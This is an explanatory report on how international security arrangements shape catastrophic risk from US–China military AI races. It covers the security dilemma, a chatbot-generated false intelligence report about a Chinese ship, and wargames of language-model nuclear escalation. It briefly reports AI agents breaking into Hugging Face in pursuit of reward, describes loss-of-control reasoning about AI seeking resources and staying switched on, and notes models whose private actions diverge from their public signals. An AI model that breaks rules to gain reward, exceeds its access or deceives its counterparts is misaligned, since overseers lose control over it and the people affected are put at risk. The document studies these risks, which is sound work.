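# How international security arrangements affect the risk of catastrophe from military AI races

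## Military AI races, catastrophic outcomes and security arrangements

A military AI race is a competition in which states speed up their work on military AI, or AI with military uses, because they expect their rivals to do so. The United States and China are the leading competitors, and both have nuclear weapons. Armed forces are putting AI into weapons, intelligence work and command, while companies in both countries compete to build the most capable general systems. A security arrangement is the pattern of rivalry, alliances, agreements and shared rules through which states manage threats to one another. The danger of a race depends partly on this arrangement and partly on the technology, but how much the arrangement matters is an open question.

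### Narrow military AI and frontier AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI systems as those that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Because this definition depends on whose system it is, it covers two rather different kinds of technology.

Narrow military AI does one job, such as identifying vehicles in satellite images, steering a drone or sorting intercepted messages. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind commercial chatbots and coding agents. Companies build these mostly for civilian customers, but a model that can repair software can also look for security flaws in an enemy's software.

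Narrow and frontier AI also pose different risks. A narrow system can misread a target or react faster than its commanders can follow, which is most dangerous in a crisis. Even without any fighting, frontier AI may escape its operators' control or give them power over everyone else. These risks mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) complain that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimates have since moved earlier.

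AI systems are also harder to inspect than missiles. Arms inspectors are used to physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument does the same for an AI system. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a human's approval for each strike, and a software update can turn one into the other. Outsiders have some hope of finding the large data centres needed to train a frontier model, but it is much harder to establish what the finished model can or will do.

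The two kinds are merging. Defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and several have formed partnerships with frontier AI companies. The Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This doesn't imply that a model will ever decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But a single military product may soon contain both kinds, so the distinction is best used to identify which risk is at stake.

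On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term for now means exactly what US law already defined as artificial intelligence, and that the order changes no statute but starts work on a new legal definition. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article published days before the signing, pointed out that the phrase was already a term of art. An American document from late 2026 that mentions "SI" may therefore be about drone navigation or payroll software, and does not necessarily claim that anyone has built a machine cleverer than people.

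### Three catastrophic outcomes

Three outcomes count as catastrophic here: a war between great powers or a nuclear war, human loss of control over AI, and lasting domination by whoever controls the strongest AI.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend, and that the operators can no longer stop them. Rendall and colleagues give the usual argument that this requires no malice, because more resources and a better chance of staying switched on help with almost any goal. They cite investigations of a July 2026 incident as early evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. In that incident, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was far less serious than an existential catastrophe, and experts remain divided about the risk. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which Rendall and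 colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

Domination by one state would change the structure of world politics. Today no government rules over the others, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, could create a hierarchy with itself at the top. Rendall and colleagues list a slightly different danger, that of being overtaken by a rival, which describes the problem from a single state's perspective. Anyone outside the winning group has reason to fear domination, whichever state wins. Even people who trust the likely winner have reason to worry about lasting domination, because nobody could remove the winner if its rule later turned out badly.

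An ordinary battlefield failure belongs in none of these classes. If a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it kills the people on the bus, and someone may have committed a war crime. But the harm is limited: investigators can look for the fault, engineers can withdraw the system, and the world's political order stays as it was. Such a failure is relevant here when it sets off something bigger, for instance when the vehicle belonged to a nuclear-armed state whose government interprets the strike as the start of a war.

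### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of an authority above states to make and enforce law, rather than chaos. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why anarchy causes trouble even among states that are content with what they have.

Part of his answer is mistrust. He borrows Rousseau's stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than eat a rabbit, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. Governments have more reason for doubt than hunters do, because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a neighbour that is peaceful today may have a different government in five years.

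The other part is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Bars on a house's windows protect the people inside without threatening their neighbours. But Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. British ministers could sincerely say that they meant no harm, but this made little difference to the Germans.

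Jervis describes how a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, assessed railway building near the Persian-Afghan border in 1903. If only Britain built, it gained a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Britain was much worse off; if both built, they wasted their money and neither gained. Nicholson concluded that building was the better choice, but he never mentioned the case in which neither side built. Arguments for an AI race are worth checking for the same omission, since they often compare winning with losing and leave out the option of not racing.

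Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if a rival cheated. A state that could survive a rival's broken promise can wait to see what happens, but one that might be destroyed has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans had this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could live with a temporary Soviet lead, while its advocates said catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got there first. People who expect AI to give someone a decisive strategic advantage are repeating the advocates' case. If they are right about the technology, coming second would be intolerable and waiting would seem foolish, but if a lead would be modest or short-lived, much of the pressure to race disappears.

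### Jervis's four situations

Anarchy is constant, yet some periods are far more peaceful than others. Jervis explained part of the variation with two questions.

One question is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to hold one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, an arms race tends to die down, because each reply can be smaller than the move that provoked it. Timing also matters, because an advantage in striking first can turn a crisis into a war. The other question is whether observers can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state that arms for conquest reveals its intentions.

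Put together, the two questions yield four situations:

- **Attack has the advantage, and nobody can tell the two apart.** Jervis called this "doubly dangerous". Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and hitting first is the best protection. No period fits perfectly, though Europe before 1914 comes close.
- **Defence has the advantage, but the two still look alike.** The dilemma persists in a milder form, because new forces protect their owner more than they threaten others. Jervis thought most of history looked like this.
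- **Attack has the advantage, and observers can tell the two apart.** Peaceful states can show what they are by what they decline to buy, and everyone gets some warning. Aggression may still succeed.
- **Defence has the advantage, and observers can tell the two apart.** This is the "doubly stable" case, in which peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces at all.

The choice of nuclear weapons can strongly affect stability. Missile submarines are hard to find, and in the 1970s their missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets. One side's submarines did not threaten the other's, so each side could build more without forcing the other to respond. This is close to double stability, provided that both sides want only a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads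 are less stable. One of them can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives both sides a reason to fire first.

Leaders' beliefs about military technology can matter more than the technology itself. Jervis argued that the technology of the early twentieth century would have allowed the doubly stable situation if leaders had understood it. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, but the generals believed that attackers had the advantage, planned to attack fast, and raced one another to mobilise in the summer of 1914.

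### Where AI fits

Jervis's question of whether attack can be told from defence is hard to answer for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take up a related problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the military and civilian uses of AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so monitoring a limit would require access to both military and economic secrets. An observer who can't tell whether a system is military also has little chance of telling whether it is defensive. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states and companies can change this by deliberately making military AI recognisable, with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify, and they want them to do so.

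Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attack or defence. Those who expect it to favour attack worry that it could help design new biological weapons. They also worry that it could undermine nuclear retaliation by finding an enemy's submarines or mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, accepts that AI may put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, but he doubts that even AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move forces at random, disconnect its networks and keep other means of delivery in reserve, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

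The point about rehearsal is hard to answer, because an attacker that misses a few submarines may still lose its cities. The usual reply is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do, just as gorillas could not have foreseen how humans would defeat them. That may be true, but it doesn't support any particular forecast.

Even if Fearon is right about AI itself, states could still go to war over it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent might launch a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. AI makes such errors easier because it cannot be counted like aircraft and tests of its abilities are imprecise. It is therefore most defensible to place AI among the cases where attack and defence look alike. Which of them has the advantage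 is unknown and probably varies from one use to the next. Leaders who assume that attack has the advantage will behave as if they were in the doubly dangerous situation, as their predecessors did in 1914.

### Three security arrangements

In open rivalry, states arm against one another without agreed limits, mainly to avoid falling behind. This is the simplest form of the security dilemma, which can arise even if no state wants war or empire.

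Hegemonic competition is a contest in which at least one state or bloc seeks lasting superiority over all others. Some American political statements about AI use the language of such a contest. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who cite these statements, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

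Jervis's theory explains conflict among states that would accept the status quo. But a state that seeks dominance threatens others on purpose, so there is no misunderstanding for reassurance to clear up. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise at realising that Jervis had later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Rivals who see a state building a data centre cannot easily tell whether it wants security or dominance.

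In cooperative security, rivals accept mutual limits, transparency or rules to reduce a shared danger. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences and scrap whole classes of missile while each kept the means to destroy the other. A lighter version relies on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as hotlines or advance notice that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control and see these measures as a tool for the meantime. Binding limits need verification, which means collecting and checking evidence that the parties are keeping them.

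| Arrangement | Incentives | Information | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | Keep pace, even at some cost to safety | Each side hides its progress and guesses at the other's | Short in a crisis if striking first seems to pay |
| Hegemonic competition | The leader tries to get out of reach; others try to stop it | Secrecy is greatest around the systems that matter most | Shortest when a decisive lead seems near |
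| Cooperative security | Hold back while others do; cheat if it looks safe and profitable | Notices, contacts or inspections replace some guesswork | Longer, if warning of a violation comes early |

The entries are expectations drawn from the theory, and nobody has measured them for AI. Real arrangements also mix the types. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States relied on deterrence but also named verifiable arms control as a goal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon shares its new command network with key allies, which combines cooperation within a bloc with competition with states outside it. Vaynman and Volpe's plan for common standards, which they call an "AI cartel", is also mixed, because a state left out could reasonably see it as a bid for dominance.

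## How AI in military decisions can escalate a crisis

Most military AI does not control weapons. It reads, sorts and summarises information, and people decide what to do with the results. A software error can still start a fight, because those people may have little else to base their decisions on.

### From an AI output to the use of force

A typical military decision has five stages. Staff collect information, analyse it and recommend a response, then a commander approves the response and forces carry it out. AI entered this process in the early stages. Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began with computer vision software that labels objects in images. Language models have since spread into analysis and report writing.

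Errors can enter at any stage. A sensor can miss something or pick up false material that an enemy planted. A language model can "hallucinate", stating something false as confidently as something true. A tool that drafts options for a commander may leave out the option of waiting. The human who approves the action should catch these errors, but can only judge the information they receive. If a summary doesn't show which claims came from an intercepted message and which from a model's guess, human approval does very little to catch errors.

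Time pressure makes this worse because people tend to skip the slowest checks first, such as calling the unit that collected the information or waiting for another satellite pass. Speed is also a major reason armed forces want these tools. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Several of CNN's sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. These are insiders' impressions, unsupported by error rates.

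### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

As Ynetnews retells it in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

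That second use of AI was probably as harmful as the first. Officers trust a standard report because they assume somebody has done the work behind it, but AI can now produce a report in that format without anyone doing the work. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated this report as accurate and prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

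Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called the operation off. It is unclear why they looked again. The system worked, though late, if the rules require such a check before any boarding, but the United States was lucky if one officer just happened to be suspicious. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is also not known what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

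This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the error. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though this may make little difference, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones. Four sources are decent evidence that the military went dangerously far in acting on a false report. The claim that it "almost started a war" is much weaker, because it is one source's opinion about something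 that didn't happen.

A boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and kept up the pressure until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port. They found nothing. American intelligence had made the mistake without AI. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The 2026 operation was riskier in some ways. China is far stronger now, and armed Americans would have boarded the ship in the middle of a war. That war was partly about nuclear weapons, so American officers were ready to believe that a Chinese ship was carrying suspicious cargo. If the two states had trusted each other more, someone might have phoned Beijing or the shipping company first.

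### AI in and around nuclear command

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke compare two ways in which military AI might cause a global catastrophe. One is a swarm of autonomous drones that hunts people on a huge scale. They find such swarms worrying but doubt that drones could cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because production limits and costs still make them a less practical way to kill millions of people than existing weapons of mass destruction.

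The chapter treats combining AI with nuclear weapons as much more dangerous. It describes six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems could make escalation more likely. AI inside a nuclear force might help decide whether a radar track is a missile. AI around it can affect what leaders believe, for example through a faulty intelligence summary or a forged video that spreads during a crisis. AI used against it might break into command networks or threaten second-strike capability.

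Human judgment can help in early warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be far larger. A machine could apply the same reasoning, but only if its designers had thought of it or it had learned something equivalent.

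States may have a reason to automate anyway. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because the enemy cannot hope that a human will lose their nerve. But automation also removes the person who might recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep that promise and still make a decision based on a briefing written by a language model, so researchers have started to test what advice such models give.

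### Language models in simulated crises

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let five language models run the governments of eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

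A Taiwan wargame from the same year points to the opposite problem, that a cautious AI adviser could invite aggression if the enemy knows about it. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team playing China moved more aggressively when an AI ran the American National Security Council, which the institute linked to the AI's tendency to minimise confrontation. Both the AI-led and human-led councils gave up two small islands, but the human-led council also sent escorted ships through China's blockade and told China that it viewed an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. The "Chinese" players were Americans, and the institute warned that they may have projected their own thinking onto China.

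Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents, in which the software replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side whose action was replaced was told about the accident.

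The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation or a higher one.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the actual use of tactical weapons, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would apparently count as having crossed the tactical line without firing anything. The second column is therefore best read as an upper limit. The last column includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed it there from a slightly lower level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

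Of all the features of Payne's games, the accidents most closely resemble the case of the Chinese ship. In the games, an opponent saw the violent act but could not know it was unintended. Similarly, if the Americans had boarded the ship, the Chinese government would have seen armed men on deck without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its highest move was typically at 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the typical figure was 900, and it won six of eight games. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that seems peaceful in an open-ended test may not stay peaceful when time is short.

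Nuclear threats usually failed. The opponent backed down to a lower level after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves. The models also never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. This is worrying, given that the Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But some of the aggression came from the design of the game. Payne gave the leaders set temperaments, and the models learned from their instructions that one leader was unpredictable. Every game also produced a winner, which most nuclear crises do not.

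Two papers from August 2026 address related questions, although neither repeats Payne's tournament. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They gave these to eight models, varying which country was making the decision, and repeated each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

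The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines also differ.

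*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much cruder choice. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game, where a nuclear launch always won and the opponent could not retaliate. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language or circumstances, but the Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less readily. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

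In a follow-up test, Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling the same model to write all its analysis in English. A staff officer would think of such an instruction as a formatting choice, but the share of runs ending in a launch rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction named Japanese instead, the share was 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gaps between 93% and the other two figures are too large to be noise.

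The three 2026 experiments produced very different rates of nuclear use. Payne's models played to beat an opponent over many turns, Touchent's could win at no risk, and Jensen's answered single policy questions. The rates therefore seem to depend at least as much on the game as on the model, and none of them is an estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis. Their sensitivity to the setup is better established, because it appears under three different designs.

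### What the simulations leave out

Real governments have more choices than these models had. Jensen and colleagues list several that their scenarios omitted, including private signals, talks with allies and requests for more information. Requests for more information matter because a closer look at the intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models often chose it. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

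None of the three 2026 experiments compared the models with people facing the same choices. Some human teams might also threaten nuclear war in a fifth of these scenarios, or give different answers if asked again. The experiments also tested models on their own, whereas a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and its users would challenge its answers. The versions tested are no longer the newest, and Jensen and colleagues say their results hold only for those versions.

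If the ship is a guide, the simulations also mostly test the wrong thing. They test what a model recommends in a given situation. As far as is known, the chatbot in the spring episode never recommended a boarding. It got a fact wrong, and humans drew a fairly reasonable conclusion from it. A model could recommend peaceful actions in every wargame and still cause an incident through a factual error.

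One result that does apply to real command is that a model can answer the same question differently a minute later. An officer who asks only once has no way of knowing this. Asking several times easily fixes the problem, but it uses up time the officer was trying to save.

### The case that AI reduces misperception

People often misread their rivals even without AI. An AI tool that searched more evidence, and wasn't affected by fatigue or ambition, might have corrected the generals of 1914 who overestimated the advantage of attacking. A second AI system, told to look for reasons to doubt the report about the Chinese ship, might also have found the error within minutes.

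Payne's experiment gives this view some support. The models predicted their opponents fairly well in games without deadlines, and Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. In one game, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it identified the same kind of spiral but escalated anyway to avoid looking weak, which suggests that understanding the security dilemma isn't enough for models or people to escape it.

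Better information about a rival can reduce the risk of panic, but it can also make an attack easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, claimed to have located more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but found the trend worrying. If Beijing can see that no American fleet is gathering, it has less reason to panic over a rumour. But the same data would help it target the ships, so Washington has reason to hide them.

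The best argument for using AI in a crisis is that it saves time. If a machine can do six hours of reading in ten minutes, a government has almost six more hours to think, make phone calls and check. But a government that expects its rival to act within the hour will use the saved time to act first. AI is therefore most likely to reduce misperception between states that need it least because they are already fairly relaxed about each other.

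### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. He promised to remove bureaucratic barriers and make sure the United States leads in military AI. The strategy includes projects for battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. It also aims to give all three million of the department's military and civilian personnel access to leading American AI models, at every classification level. Within five months, more than 1.3 million of them had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, according to TechRadar.

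Officials told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for checking what the tools produce. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. Another said that errors like the one about the ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some bureaucratic barriers are pointless, but others exist so that a second person reads the report, and officials following a strategy that treats speed as the goal will have trouble telling which are which.

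It is harder to say how much of this haste comes from rivalry. American officials say they must not fall behind China, but any large bureaucracy would like to do its paperwork faster, and the companies selling the tools have their own reasons to encourage it. The war with Iran added to the demand. Hegseth said that American forces were using "every tool of AI" in the war, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The Pentagon would probably have adopted chatbots without a Chinese rival. Rivalry better explains why it was willing to give them to millions of people before agreeing on how to check the chatbots' output.

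Competition between suppliers also makes it hard for any one of them to slow the military's adoption of AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made their own arrangements in May.

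Much less is known about China. *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study by the private intelligence company Recorded Future, examines how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) views and uses generative AI in intelligence work. It draws on military newspapers, research by PLA personnel, patent applications and procurement records. The company warns that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. Articles and patent applications show interest within the PLA or the defence industry, and purchases are stronger evidence, but none of these shows how much Chinese commanders rely on the technology.

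Recorded Future also raises the possibility that generative AI could make open-source intelligence less valuable, and that Chinese counterintelligence organisations could use it for this purpose. This would be a serious problem for any analyst who feeds open sources into a chatbot. No rival seems to have caused the chatbot's mistake about the ship, but one who knew how such tools work could try to cause a similar mistake by forging a few shipping records.

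The public learned about the American mistake because insiders talked to reporters. A similar mistake in China would be much less likely to reach the press, so American planners can't tell whether the PLA checks its AI more carefully than they do or hardly at all. If they assume the PLA is skimping on checks to move faster, they have a reason to do the same.

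## Why rivals race and how racing reduces safety

Two sensible governments can each speed up in response to the other. Whether they can avoid this depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whether or not the other races, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, the stag hunt that Jervis took from Rousseau, each side does better by racing only if the other races. The tables give an example of each, with State A's payoff first in every cell and higher numbers better.

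Trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a state gets for racing alone, which is 2 in the first and 12 in the second. A state that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back in the first table, because it gets 10 for doing so and only 2 for racing, but in the second it will race even if it trusts its rival completely.

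In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The first table uses their numbers, with the payoffs in the usual order. They are responding to Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about survival above all. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that racing would be a terrible choice if they were true.

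A rival that sees the advantage coming may attack to prevent it. An advantage that large probably also requires a very sudden leap in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. If the state failed to control it, the system could defeat any army, including the state's own. Even if the state kept control, the handful of people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. A state that races alone faces all of these dangers, so it should prefer a world in which nobody races.

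Holding back also doesn't require much trust. With the numbers in the first table, it is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance (11%) that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

### Where the argument could fail

Katzke and Futerman are wrong if a state gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. That is hard to imagine for a state that only wants to survive, because it is already safe when nobody races. Winning would add little to its safety, and the dangers of racing would matter a lot.

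A government that wants to dominate might instead value sole control of superintelligence at 20 and failure at 0. Racing alone is then worth more than 10 if the government thinks its chance of success is above 50%. An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction, and who doubts that China would risk nuclear war over a data centre, would easily estimate a chance that high. One such government is enough to start a race, because even a rival in a trust dilemma will race in response.

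Katzke and Futerman assume defensive motives because advocates of racing usually claim them. But they also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance". Neither phrase suggests a willingness to settle for parity. Analysts also disagree about whether to call the race a trust dilemma. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper titled *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. The trust dilemma describes well how a cautious government should reason, but it is less reliable for predicting what real governments will do.

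The 11% figure is also fragile. It depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to be in a mutual race, and the table gives these outcomes nearly equal payoffs, 0 and 1. If holding back alone were worth −20, a state would need to be 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. That number is fair, since Katzke and Futerman treat being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. They could answer that a mutual race is almost as bad because it may end in war or extinction, and lowering its payoff to −19 does bring the threshold back to 11%. So the disagreement is about how dangerous the race would be, which a payoff table can't settle.

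### A model of cutting corners

A team that has decided to race must still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

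A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

People have disagreed about whether a rival's victory would be worse than catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which puts his enmity below 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

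Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The runner-up can win if it cuts its safety far enough, so the leader has to keep its own safety low enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by doing this. The highest safety level that meets this condition is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a limit of 1.

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5. A runner-up that accepts defeat then has a 50% chance of living with a rival's working AI, which it values at 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.1. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1. That would give it about a 10% chance of the full prize of 1, which is also worth about 0.1, so it gains nothing by trying to win.

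If the gap were halved to 0.2 and the leader stayed at a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost three times as much to it as losing. The leader therefore cuts its level to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

| Gap in capability | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.8 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
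| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |

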